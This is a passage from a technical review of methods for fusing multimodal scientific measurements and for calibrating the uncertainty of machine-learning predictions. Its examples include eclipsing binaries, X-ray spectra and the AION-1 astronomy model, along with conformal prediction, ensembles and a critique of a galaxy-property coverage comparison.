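*Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) derives this rule for detecting objects with a colour camera and a thermal camera. If the cameras give probabilities of 80% and 70% that an object is a person, and it was equally likely beforehand to be a person or not, the rule gives 90%. Averaging gives 75%, which is lower than the colour camera's 80% even though the cameras agree. The rule outperformed earlier methods by more than 13% in relative terms, and it helped even when the detectors were not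 independent. Dividing by the prior made only a marginal difference. But these results measure detection accuracy, which depends on how the scores rank the detections. The ranking can be correct even if every probability is too close to 0 or 1, so the results do not show that the independence assumption is harmless for calibration.

### Errors that two measurements share

Suppose two estimates of $\theta$ each have variance 1, their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the prior is flat. The rule for independent measurements averages the two and gives the average a variance of 1/2. Its true variance is

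$$\frac{1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.8}{4} = 0.9,$$

so the nominal 90% interval has a coverage of

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(1.645\sqrt{\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}}\right) - 1 = 2\,\Phi(1.226) - 1 \approx 0.78.$$

A correct interval would be 34% wider than the rule's interval and only 5% narrower than the interval from one estimate alone. The rule makes it 29% narrower. More measurements of the same kind make the problem worse. With three estimates whose pairwise correlations are all 0.8, coverage falls to 69%, because the stated variance keeps shrinking as estimates are added, while the true variance cannot fall below 0.8.

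The two estimates also agree unusually well. Their difference has a variance of 0.4, compared with 2 if their errors were independent, and an astronomer could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. If the individual error bars are trustworthy, the astronomer can measure this variance across many stars to detect that the errors are correlated, without knowing any true ages.

Calibration and physical models are common sources of shared errors. If two instruments are calibrated against the same standard star, an error in that star's catalogued brightness shifts both measurements. Hough and Bloom (2026), in *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries*, take the temperatures, radii and luminosities of their simulated stars from one set of stellar evolution models, with a tolerance of about 5%. They warn that another set could shift these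 properties together, in a way the tolerance does not fully capture.

Measurements can also be dependent when nothing is wrong with the instruments or models. Dust between a star and the telescope reddens both the star's spectrum and its colours in an image, which can make the star look cooler in both. The two measurements may be independent given the temperature and the dust, but not given the temperature alone. Applying the rule to the joint distribution of temperature and dust, and then averaging over the dust, accounts for this dependence. A shared calibration offset can be treated in the same way if the model includes it.

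### Where to join the measurements

A network trained on paired measurements does not need the independence assumption. Its designers can join the raw inputs, join embeddings (the lists of numbers that separate encoder networks produce from each measurement), or train separate models and combine only the final probabilities. The names for these choices vary between papers. Chen and colleagues call joining embeddings "mid-fusion", but Schmitt, Odole and colleagues (2023) call it "late fusion" in *Fuse It or Lose It*.

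| Joined parts | What the model can learn | Irregular sampling and unequal sizes | How a fault in one modality spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Relations between individual data points, given enough paired examples | Needs a common format, or layers that accept different lengths; a long input can swamp a short one | Can alter the features taken from every modality |
| Embeddings | Relations that survive each encoder's compression | Each modality has a suitable encoder with an output of chosen size | Starts in one part of the joint embedding, then affects the whole prediction |
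| Final probabilities | Nothing about relations between modalities | Each model handles its own format and can train on unpaired data | Stays in one factor, but that factor can outweigh or veto the others |

Schmitt and colleagues compared the first two options using neural posterior estimation, which trains a network on simulated pairs of parameters and data to output the distribution of the parameters given the data. One experiment had ten unknowns, each with a prior of $N(0,1)$. The first source gave five noisy readings of each unknown. The second gave a 20-step random path that drifted at a rate set by the unknown.

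Everything is Gaussian here, so the exact answer can be calculated. The precision (one divided by the variance) is 6 with the readings alone and about 13 with the path alone. Both include the prior's precision of 1, so the fusion rule gives $6 + 13 - 1 = 18$. An ideal method would remove 94.4% of the prior variance, and the networks that joined embeddings removed 94%. Networks that joined the inputs with an attention layer, which uses one source to select the relevant parts of the other, gave less accurate results than the path alone, whichever source was used to select.

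Joining the embeddings improved accuracy but worsened calibration. The typical gap between stated and actual coverage was 1.4 percentage points for the readings, 3.4 for the path and 4.7 for the joined embeddings. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the path network's poor calibration spread into the combined result. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the combined gap was larger than either single gap.

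Another experiment used three pulse recordings from each of 4,374 simulated patients. The recordings lasted between 1.8 and 2.2 seconds, began at random moments and had different noise levels, so the inputs could not simply be stacked. Joining embeddings gave the best combination of accuracy and information gain, but calibration was again poor. In an experiment on reaction times and brain signals, the two inputs had matching formats and could be stacked directly, but separate encoders were more accurate, with no clear difference in calibration. The combined distribution therefore needs to be tested even when each modality's model is well calibrated.

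### Diffraction patterns and element lists

Materials scientists identify a crystalline compound by its X-ray diffraction pattern, a series of peaks whose positions depend on the spacing of the atoms. Compounds with similar structures can have nearly the same peaks, but a list of the elements in the sample can often tell them apart. In *Multimodal transformers with elemental priors for phase classification of X-ray diffraction spectra*, Ji, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 30 million simulated patterns of lead-halide perovskites and their decomposition products. The network splits each pattern into short segments, turns the segments and the element names into embeddings, and processes all the embeddings together from the first layer.

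Accuracy on single compounds was 78.4% from the pattern alone and 86.9% with a list of elements. It reached 93.4% when the list also included organic molecules from the ingredients, which the usual elemental analysis cannot detect.

Ji and colleagues also tried combining final probabilities. They gave equal probability to every compound consistent with the element list, and combined this with the output of a network trained only on patterns. With fewer than 10,000 training patterns, this worked better than joining inputs because the element list ruled out impossible compounds without any training. With more than a million, joining inputs worked better, which Ji and colleagues attribute to correlations between the two modalities. Another possible reason is that a network given the elements can base its prediction on the few peaks that distinguish the remaining candidates.

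Both designs are vulnerable to a wrong element list. When the final probabilities are combined, leaving one of the right compound's elements off the list gives that compound a probability of zero, however clear the pattern is. To test joined inputs, Ji and colleagues gave every pattern the same label, for formamidinium, lead and iodine. The predictions then clustered around formamidinium lead iodide, whatever material the pattern came from. For element lists that allow only one compound, the list accounted for more than 90% of the network's score, so the pattern could do little to correct a wrong list. A network could learn to rely less on the list, but only if its training data included wrong lists.

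These accuracies come from simulated patterns. The tests on real data covered four samples, including a degraded film in which part of the original material had escaped as a gas. The network ranked all the compounds in that film among its top four candidates. Neither set of tests checked whether the stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

### When a second measurement adds little

*Interpretable Multimodal Machine Learning Analysis of X-ray Absorption Near-Edge Spectra* (Na Narong, Zachko and colleagues, 2024) combines two measurements that overlap more. An X-ray absorption spectrum depends on the electrons and surroundings of one chosen element. A pair distribution function describes how often pairs of atoms in the material lie a given distance apart. The researchers simulated both for oxides of titanium, manganese, iron and copper, and joined 100 values from each into a single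 input. Random forests (collections of decision trees) then predicted the metal's oxidation state, its number of neighbouring atoms and the average distance to them.

The absorption spectrum alone usually did better than the pair distribution function alone, even for distances. Adding the pair distribution function did not improve predictions of oxidation state for three of the four metals. The absorption spectrum accounted for about 80% of the information the forests used. Distance predictions improved clearly only for copper, where the typical error fell from 3.9% to 3.5%.

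Combining measurements helps when their models fail on different samples, as they mostly did for iron. Each measurement alone scored 0.93 out of 1 at predicting the number of iron's neighbours, and the combination was noticeably better. Of the iron samples that the absorption model misclassified, the other model classified 79% correctly. For the other metals this share was 30% or less, because the two models tended to fail on the same samples. Shared errors also explain why, for the two correlated estimates above, a second measurement as good as the first narrowed the correct interval by only 5%.

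Part of the problem was that a pair distribution function mixes distances around the metal with distances between all the other atoms. When Na Narong and colleagues kept only the distances from the metal, the error for copper from the combined measurements fell to 3.0%, but it was slightly lower still without the absorption spectrum. In exact inference, an extra measurement cannot increase the expected squared error, but a model trained on limited data can lose accuracy when it has more inputs to fit. In real experiments, the two techniques may also have incompatible systematic errors, which these simulations leave out.

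### An eclipsing-binary system, step by step

Hough and Bloom built a system for inferring the properties of detached eclipsing binaries, pairs of separate stars that pass in front of each other as seen from Earth. Surveys have found hundreds of thousands of eclipsing systems, but fewer than 400 detached ones have masses and radii known to within 2–3%, because that precision normally requires repeated high-quality spectra to measure the stars' velocities. Their system replaces those spectra with data that surveys already collect. It uses four light curves from two surveys and a spectral energy distribution (SED), which is a set of brightnesses in up to 23 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. It also uses the orbital period, the parallax (the small yearly shift in position that indicates distance) and the parallax's uncertainty as metadata.

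The training data come from a simulator that draws a total mass, a mass ratio, an age, a chemical composition and the shape and orientation of the orbit, and takes the temperatures, radii and luminosities from the stellar evolution models. Distance and dust come from a joint distribution based on real binaries and a map of the galaxy's dust. Together these make up 16 parameters. A physics code computes the light curves and SED, and the simulator adds observation times and noise modelled on real surveys. It adds noise to the light curves, SED and parallax in separate steps, so the network would learn about a calibration error they share only if the simulation included one.

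Each modality then goes through its own encoder. The system first divides each light curve by its median brightness, which preserves the shape of the eclipses but removes the absolute brightness, which the SED provides. It then pads and masks the curves, as Rizhko and Bloom did, but allows up to 2,000 points in each. The encoders turn each light curve into 128 numbers, the SED into 64 and the metadata into 16. The joint embedding $h$ therefore has 592 numbers, 512 of them from the light curves.

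A normalizing flow turns $h$ into a predictive distribution over all 16 parameters. It starts from a simple distribution $p_0$, in this case a mixture of four Gaussians, and reshapes it through 16 invertible steps that depend on $h$. If $f_h$ is the map from the parameters back to the simple distribution, the predicted density is

$$q(\theta \mid x) = p_0\big(f_h(\theta)\big)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f_h(\theta)}{\partial \theta}\right|.$$

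The determinant accounts for how much the map stretches or squeezes each region. The resulting distribution can be skewed, have several peaks and include correlations between parameters, such as temperature and dust.

Training minimises the average of $-\log q(\theta \mid x)$ at the true parameters of the simulated systems. This is a proper scoring rule, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, training recovers the exact distribution under the simulator. The prior enters only once, through the mix of simulated systems, so no extra copies of it need to be divided out. The trained network takes about 0.45 milliseconds per binary, while a conventional fit with the full physics code takes about 360 hours on 80 processor cores.

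The system runs on software that Zhang, Bloom and colleagues (2023) describe in *nbi*. The original package can also correct a network's output when the likelihood is computable, by giving each sampled set of parameters $\theta_i$ the weight

$$w_i \propto \frac{p(x \mid \theta_i)\,p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i \mid x)}.$$

An accurate network gives nearly equal weights, so if a few samples have almost all the weight, the network's distribution was poor. Reweighting corrects the network's errors but not errors in the physical model, because the likelihood comes from that same model.

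### How well the binary system is calibrated

Hough and Bloom tested the network on 4,999 simulated binaries held out from training. For each one, they ranked the true value of every parameter among samples from the predicted distribution. A calibrated model produces every rank equally often, and the ranks were approximately uniform for all 16 parameters. Coverage of the 50%, 68%, 90% and 95% intervals was within about 1 to 2 percentage points of the target. Coverage was 1 to 3 points too low for the angle that gives the orientation of an elliptical orbit.

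Hough and Bloom attribute the small deviations to chance, but they base this on about 1,000 trials. With 4,999 trials, the standard error at the 90% level is only 0.4 points, so some of the deviations are probably real, though too small to matter for most purposes.

The 68% interval for age typically spans a factor of 27. The prior, before the simulator rejects unphysical systems, spans a factor of about 50, so the measurements narrow the age only slightly. For such a parameter, a network could pass these tests by returning something close to the prior. The tests are more demanding for the orbit's tilt and the stars' sizes relative to the orbit, which the data determine closely.

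Hough and Bloom found that smaller flows often had a slightly lower validation loss but wider intervals, and they chose a larger flow with tight intervals and good coverage. That choice deserves some caution, because the loss is a proper scoring rule and a lower value normally indicates a better distribution. The larger flow's intervals could also be too narrow for some kinds of binary, even though coverage is good on average over all of them.

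To find out what each modality contributes, they trained separate networks on six subsets of the inputs and compared the widths of the 68% intervals on 300 test systems:

- The light curves determine the geometry. With the SED alone, intervals for the orbit's tilt and the stars' relative sizes were about 20 times wider.
- The SED determines temperature and dust. Without it, those intervals were 3 to 9 times wider.
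- Distance depends mainly on the SED. Its interval was about 4 times wider with the SED alone and 14 times wider with the metadata alone.
- The stars' radii need all three, and removing any one made them much less certain.

A few intervals became slightly narrower when the metadata were removed. Hough and Bloom suggest that the parallax ties temperature to distance and so broadens the intervals. That can happen for an individual binary, but in exact inference extra data cannot increase the average variance. Imperfect training, chance among the 300 systems or the use of median widths may also contribute. Predictions from each subset had typical biases below 20% of the stated uncertainty. Hough and Bloom take this as a sign that the predictions stayed calibrated, but an interval with little bias can still be too narrow, and they report coverage only for the full model.

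All of these tests used held-out simulations from the same simulator as the training data, so they cannot show where the simulator differs from real binaries. Hough and Bloom name two likely differences. Their simulated population resembles all the binaries in a volume of space, while real catalogues contain a higher proportion of bright binaries and therefore more giant stars. The masses, ages and compositions also depend on the chosen stellar evolution models. Hough and Bloom leave testing the system on real binaries with independently measured properties to future work.

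### How AION-1 puts different data into one format

The binary system needs a new simulator and new training for each kind of object. Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) instead trained one general model, *AION-1*, on more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars from five surveys. The model turns 39 kinds of data into tokens (entries from a fixed list of codes), much as language models do with text.

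For images, each of the nine colour bands from two surveys gets its own channel, and a mask marks the bands missing from an image. An encoder compresses each 96 × 96 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid and assigns a code to each position. During training, a decoder reconstructs the image from the codes, and errors in noisy pixels count for less.

Each spectrum is placed on a common grid of 8,704 wavelengths, along with the stated noise at each wavelength. An encoder turns the spectrum into a sequence of 273 codes, each chosen from a set of 1,024, and a separate token represents the spectrum's overall brightness.

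Single numbers, such as a brightness or a parallax, need no encoder. AION-1 converts each value $x$ to its rank in the training data and then to a standard normal scale,

$$z = \Phi^{-1}\big(F(x)\big),$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of training values at or below $x$. It then rounds $z$ to one of 1,024 levels. This gives fine resolution where values are common and coarse resolution where they are rare. Roughly the top 0.1% of values share a single token, and so does any value beyond the training range, so the model cannot tell an extreme object from an even more extreme one by that number alone.

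Each token also carries a label for its data type and survey, which gives the model some information about the instrument. The spectrum tokens include the stated noise, but the image encoder receives only the brightnesses, so the model has to infer any change in the noise of one survey's images from the images themselves.

Tokens from all modalities then enter one transformer, the type of network behind most language models. During training, it receives up to 256 tokens from an object and predicts other, hidden tokens from the same object. Parker and colleagues pick one modality at random to supply the first tokens, so that modalities with many tokens don't always crowd out those with few. An object doesn't need data from every modality, because the model can learn from pairs of surveys that observed the same object.

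AION-1's predictions became more accurate as it was given more modalities. Its smallest version explained 0.75 of the variance in galaxies' redshifts, which indicate distance, using brightnesses alone, 0.93 when images were added, and 1.00 when spectra were added too. For the ages of their stars, the share rose from 0.35 to 0.45 and then 0.53. The gain over the best single modality can be small, though. For chemical composition, a network trained only on spectra scored 0.62, and AION-1 scored 0.61 with all three modalities.

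For a single number such as redshift, AION-1 outputs a probability for each of the 1,024 levels, which is already a predictive distribution. The independence problem returns for longer outputs such as spectra, because the model samples tokens in groups and treats those within a group as independent given the tokens it already has. Suppose two tokens must match and each has two equally likely values. Independent sampling makes them disagree half the time, even though each token's probabilities are right. Parker and colleagues warn that, for this reason, generated spectra and images can look convincing and still be miscalibrated.

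One recommended approach is to keep the encoder fixed and train a small network on its embeddings, using labelled objects selected in the same way as those in the intended study. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Tame-Narvaez, Ćiprijanović and Trivedi, 2026) uses this approach to compare seven methods of producing intervals.

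## Producing intervals and comparing the methods

A network trained to minimise squared error outputs a single estimate with no measure of its uncertainty. To get an interval, developers can change what the network outputs, compare several networks, or measure the network's errors on a calibration set. These approaches capture different parts of the uncertainty, which explains most of the results of the AION-1 comparison.

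### A network that outputs a mean and a variance

The simplest change is to give the network two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and train it with the Gaussian log-likelihood, the same rule used to score the Ariel pipelines. For a group of similar cases whose squared errors average $s^2$, the likelihood is highest at $\sigma^2 = s^2$. The network can therefore learn that age estimates are noisier for faint stars than for bright ones.

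This variance is aleatoric uncertainty. It leaves out uncertainty about what the network has learned, and nothing in the training makes it grow for stars unlike any in the training set. It can also be too small for stars like those in the training set, because an overfitted network makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data.

A Gaussian is also limited to a single peak. Suppose a star is equally likely to be 0.5 or 8.5 billion years old. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 4.5 billion years and a standard deviation of 4 billion, so its 90% interval runs from −2.1 to 11.1 billion years and is centred on an age the star cannot have. A normalizing flow, like the one in the eclipsing-binary system, can represent both peaks.

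### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble adds an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train five networks of the kind just described on the same data, using different random starting values. As in any average over models, the combined variance is the mean of the networks' own variances, which estimates the noise in the data, plus the variance of their mean predictions, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. The second estimate is incomplete because networks with the same design and training data can all make the same mistake.

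A common shortcut is to train the networks on squared error and use only their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested it on predicting the release years of songs, and its 80% intervals contained only 20% of the true years. In predicting concrete strength, the shortcut had an average negative log-likelihood of 16.07, where lower is better. A single network with a learned variance scored 3.22, and an ensemble of five scored 3.06. On familiar data, then, most of the improvement came from the learned variance, and the ensemble added little.

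Dropout, which the Ariel baselines used, offers a cheaper way to get disagreement from one network. During training, it switches off random units so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep it on at prediction time and treat the results of $T$ runs as predictions from different plausible networks. Their predictive variance is the variance of the $T$ results plus a noise term $1/\tau$, where

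$$\tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, $N$ the number of training cases, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty on large weights, and $l$ a length scale that expresses how smooth the function should be. The noise term is the same for every input. The derivation applies to networks trained with dropout, because this training makes the randomly thinned networks approximate a distribution over plausible networks.

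### Quantile regression

Quantile regression estimates the ends of the interval directly, without assuming a Gaussian shape. It replaces squared error with the pinball loss. For an estimate $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$ (now a probability, not Gal and Ghahramani's precision), the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y>q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

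At the 95% level, the loss for an estimate that is too low is 19 times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount. Raising the estimate slightly reduces the loss by 0.95 per unit for each true value above it and increases the loss by 0.05 per unit for each one below it. These effects balance when 5% of true values lie above the estimate, which makes it the 95% quantile. Training one output at the 5% level and another at the 95% level gives a 90% interval that can be lopsided and can vary in width.

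Like the mean-and-variance network, quantile regression captures noise in the data but not uncertainty about the model itself, and its coverage depends on how well the network has learned the quantiles. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) found that nominal 90% intervals covered an average of 88.5% of cases with neural networks and 92.6% with random forests across eleven datasets. They also cite an earlier experiment in which the coverage of nominal 95% intervals ranged from 95% to well below 50%, depending on the training settings.

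### Temperature scaling for classifiers

A classifier already outputs a probability for each class, but the probabilities are often too close to 0 or 1. Temperature scaling corrects this with one number, $T$. The network computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the corrected probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With two classes, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a 95% chance of being a binary (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 81% (odds of 4.4 to 1). Developers choose the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood on a calibration set.

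*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. For a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the gap from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with a full matrix of weights and more than 10,000 parameters, overfitted the calibration set and increased the gap to 25.5%.

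Because $T$ is positive, the most probable class stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property. They also warn that a classifier may get every case in a small calibration set right. The likelihood then keeps rising as $T$ approaches zero, and the corrected probability of the predicted class approaches one for every input. Requiring $T \ge 1$ prevents this, but it also prevents correcting an underconfident model.

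Temperature scaling adjusts total uncertainty without separating data noise from model uncertainty. A single $T$ cannot correct a model that is overconfident about faint stars and underconfident about bright ones. Mugnai and colleagues ran into the same limitation when they multiplied all their uncertainties for Ariel by one factor.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors the model has actually made. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present it as a recipe that works with any trained model. For the ages of stars and a target of 90%, with 99 calibration stars, the steps are:

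1. Train the model without using the calibration stars.
2. Predict the age of each calibration star and record the absolute error.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, for example 0.8 billion years.
4. For each new star, report the predicted age plus or minus 0.8 billion years.

The 90th error is the right one because the new star also has an error, which makes 100 in total. If all 100 stars are exchangeable, the new star's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error when its rank is 90 or less, which has a probability of 90%. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the method takes the $k$th smallest error, where

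$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

and, provided there are no ties between errors,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr\{Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\} \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With fewer than nine calibration cases, a 90% guarantee requires an infinite interval, because $k$ exceeds $n$.

The proof assumes nothing about the model or the distribution of its errors, so a bad model still gets 90% coverage, but with wide intervals. The width reflects both noise and ignorance, averaged over the calibration stars.

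The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With a single set of 99 stars, the coverage of future stars typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. With 10,000 stars, the difference is typically about 0.3 percentage points.

The proof depends on exchangeability. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but if the new stars are fainter than the calibration stars, their errors tend to have higher ranks and the proof no longer holds. Weighted and online versions of the method can correct for some of these shifts.

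For a classifier, the method uses one minus the predicted probability of the true class in place of the error, and outputs a set of classes. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this version produces the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often.

### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

Constant-width intervals have the same problem. They are too wide where the noise is small and too narrow where it is large, yet their average coverage can still be correct. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) includes a test problem built to show this, in which the noise grows in regions with little data.

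Barber and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee coverage at every input without assumptions, because the data cannot rule out an abrupt change at one point. Consider a star with measurements $x$ and two possible worlds that are identical except in a tiny region around $x$, where all the ages are very different in the second world. If the region is small enough, the training and calibration data almost certainly contain no star from it, so they look the same in both worlds and the method gives the same interval. To keep the guarantee, that interval would have to contain the ages in both worlds. Since those ages can be arbitrarily far apart, the interval must have infinite expected length.

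Assuming that ages change smoothly with the measurements rules out the second world. Another option is to guarantee coverage only within groups chosen in advance, such as ranges of brightness. *Efficient and minimal length parametric conformal prediction regions* (2019) defines this as local validity. Running split conformal prediction separately in each group achieves local validity, but every group then needs its own calibration cases. *Conformal prediction with localization* (2019) avoids fixed groups by giving more weight to calibration cases near the new one.

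### Conformal intervals that vary in width

The recipe also works with other measures of error, and the choice determines how the interval's width varies. A locally weighted method divides each calibration error by an estimate $\hat\sigma(x)$ of its typical size, finds the appropriate quantile $Q$ of these ratios, and reports $\hat\mu(x) \pm Q\,\hat\sigma(x)$. The estimate can come from a mean-and-variance network, an ensemble, or a separate model that predicts the size of the errors.

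Romano and colleagues point out that this separate model is trained on errors from the training data. If the network has overfitted, those errors are nearly zero and provide little information about which new cases are difficult. A larger $Q$ keeps coverage correct, but the widths adapt less well than they could.

Their own method, conformalized quantile regression (CQR), starts from the two estimated quantiles and measures how far each calibration value $y_i$ lies outside them:

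$$E_i = \max\{\hat q_{0.05}(x_i) - y_i,\; y_i - \hat q_{0.95}(x_i)\}.$$

If the predicted interval runs from 2 to 5 billion years, a true age of 5.4 gives $E = 0.4$, and a true age of 4 gives $E = -1$. With 99 calibration stars, CQR extends both ends of every interval by the 90th smallest $E$. If that value is negative, the intervals shrink.

Romano and colleagues used neural networks to compare these methods on eleven datasets. All three covered about 90% of cases. Measured in units of the average size of the quantity being predicted, the average widths were 2.16 for constant-width intervals, 1.81 for locally weighted ones and 1.40 for CQR. Intervals from quantile networks without the conformal step averaged 1.49. Part of CQR's advantage comes from a tuning step that chooses which quantiles to estimate. CQR has only the same guarantee as the simpler methods, so its coverage can still be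 wrong for particular kinds of input.

### The AION-1 comparison

Tame-Narvaez and colleagues compared seven methods on a single task, estimating five properties of galaxies from brightnesses, images and spectra together. They used the smallest version of AION-1, which has 300 million parameters and turns each galaxy's data into an embedding of 768 numbers. For each property, they trained a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units to predict the value from the embedding by minimizing squared error.

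The labels come from the PROVABGS catalogue, whose values are derived by fitting physical models to galaxies' observed light. The dataset has 34,844 galaxies for training, 14,934 for calibration and 11,362 for testing. The networks explained 0.98 of the variance in redshift, 0.89 in stellar mass, 0.85 in age, 0.63 in metallicity (the share of heavier elements) and 0.86 in specific star-formation rate (the rate per unit of stellar mass).

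Five of the seven methods are conformal: constant-width split conformal prediction, a locally weighted version, CQR, and two versions of Locally Valid and Discriminative (LVD). The other two are a five-network ensemble and dropout with 100 passes. LVD learns which galaxies are similar and gives more weight to similar calibration galaxies. The second version, weighted LVD, also divides the errors by their predicted size. Tame-Narvaez and colleagues ran each LVD version twice, once on the AION-1 embedding and once on the 256 numbers in the small network's last hidden layer, so the seven methods give nine sets of results.

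All the intervals have a target of 90%. The table gives coverage over all test galaxies, with coverage in the upper and lower 10% of each property in brackets:

| Method | Redshift | Stellar mass | Age | Metallicity | Star-formation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 89.5 (75.6) | 89.5 (75.3) | 90.1 (86.4) | 89.1 (83.2) | 89.6 (78.5) |
| Locally weighted | 89.5 (78.0) | 89.9 (83.1) | 90.8 (89.4) | 88.4 (86.5) | 89.6 (84.2) |
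| CQR | 90.0 (89.8) | 89.8 (83.1) | 90.8 (87.1) | 88.9 (75.9) | 90.3 (83.9) |
| LVD, hidden layer | 89.6 (84.3) | 88.8 (79.9) | 90.7 (88.3) | 90.5 (86.3) | 89.4 (79.6) |
| LVD, AION-1 | 91.4 (87.4) | 90.1 (79.3) | 90.6 (87.3) | 89.1 (84.1) | 91.2 (83.7) |
| Weighted LVD, hidden layer | 90.1 (83.9) | 88.8 (79.8) | 92.6 (91.2) | 88.4 (88.1) | 89.4 (79.5) |
| Weighted LVD, AION-1 | 91.4 (87.7) | 89.7 (83.4) | 91.1 (87.6) | 87.9 (85.5) | 89.6 (84.9) |
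| Ensemble | 38.1 (34.6) | 11.7 (9.9) | 21.6 (29.1) | 18.9 (13.8) | 22.5 (22.3) |
| Dropout | 99.2 (98.4) | 99.8 (99.2) | 97.5 (94.9) | 56.7 (54.0) | 99.4 (97.7) |

The average widths of the intervals were as follows, with mass, metallicity and star-formation rate on logarithmic scales:

| Method | Redshift | Stellar mass | Age | Metallicity | Star-formation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 0.040 | 0.594 | 0.143 | 1.791 | 0.725 |
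| Locally weighted | 0.040 | 0.558 | 0.141 | 1.617 | 0.677 |
| CQR | 0.054 | 0.667 | 0.153 | 1.571 | 0.711 |
| LVD, hidden layer | 0.039 | 0.563 | 0.142 | 1.695 | 0.705 |
| LVD, AION-1 | 0.041 | 0.575 | 0.141 | 1.681 | 0.708 |
| Weighted LVD, hidden layer | 0.041 | 0.563 | 0.154 | 1.523 | 0.702 |
| Weighted LVD, AION-1 | 0.041 | 0.554 | 0.142 | 1.574 | 0.673 |
| Ensemble | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.022 | 0.217 | 0.125 |
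| Dropout | 0.109 | 2.173 | 0.228 | 0.757 | 2.055 |

Tame-Narvaez and colleagues conclude that conformal methods achieve coverage within about one percentage point of 90%, while ensembles and dropout fail to calibrate reliably. They prefer LVD.

The first conclusion is roughly right, but 11 of the 35 conformal results miss the target by more than a point, nine of them from LVD. The paper gives no error bars, but with these sample sizes, chance alone should move the coverage of the three methods without LVD by about 0.4 points. Their metallicity shortfalls of 0.9 to 1.6 points are larger than chance would readily explain, so the calibration and test galaxies may not be fully exchangeable.

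### Why the ensemble and dropout did so badly

The five networks in the ensemble were trained on squared error, and their intervals came only from their disagreement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had warned against this shortcut, and it failed here in the same way. For stellar mass, the ensemble's intervals were a tenth as wide as the constant-width conformal ones. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, disagreement supplied about 1% of the variance needed for 90% coverage, and the missing noise term accounts for nearly all the rest. The 12–38% coverage is therefore evidence against leaving out the noise, but it is little evidence about ensembles built as recommended.

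Tame-Narvaez and colleagues also departed from the published dropout method by adding dropout at prediction time to networks trained without it and by leaving out the noise term. The spread of the results then mostly measures how much the predictions change when a random tenth of the network's units are dropped, which has no fixed relation to the size of the errors. The spread was much too large for four properties and too small for metallicity, where coverage was 56.7%. The paper describes the whole coverage range of 57–99% as overcoverage, which is wrong for metallicity.

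The conformal methods also used 14,934 labelled galaxies to set their interval widths, while the ensemble and dropout had no such correction. Dividing each calibration error by the ensemble's spread and applying the conformal procedure would have brought the ensemble's coverage close to 90% too. A fairer comparison would give every method the same calibration set, then measure which has the narrowest intervals and the most even coverage across kinds of galaxy.

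### The "worst-predicted" galaxies

Tame-Narvaez and colleagues also measured coverage among the 10% of test galaxies with the worst predictions. CQR covered 44–66% of them, depending on the property, and the LVD versions covered 10–42%. The constant-width method covered none of them for four properties and 0.7% for age.

For a constant-width interval, this result follows from arithmetic. The interval misses a galaxy when the error exceeds a fixed size, so a 90% interval misses the 10% of galaxies with the largest errors, which are the galaxies in this group. Age is the one exception because its overall coverage was 90.07%. The extra 0.07% of galaxies covered were in the worst tenth and made up 0.7% of it.

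A score of zero can be the correct result. If every galaxy had the same amount of noise, the best intervals would all have the same width and score zero. A useless method that gave an infinite interval to a random 90% of galaxies and an empty one to the rest would score 90%. CQR's high scores show that its intervals differ from constant-width ones, but not that they are wider for galaxies that are difficult to predict. A useful test would identify those galaxies from information available before the true value is known, such as faintness or the noise in the spectrum.

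The figures for the upper and lower 10% of each property have a milder form of this problem. The paper does not specify whether true or predicted values define these groups. If true values do, even perfectly calibrated 90% intervals should cover less than 90% of these galaxies, because the model tends to underestimate the highest values and overestimate the lowest. If errors were Gaussian and the model explained 63% of the variance, as it does for metallicity, such intervals would cover only about 76%. CQR's 75.9% coverage for metallicity could therefore be as good as possible. Comparisons between methods remain informative where coverage and width differ clearly. For redshift, CQR's coverage of the extremes was 14 percentage points higher than the constant-width method's, but its intervals were 35% wider.

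### The case for LVD

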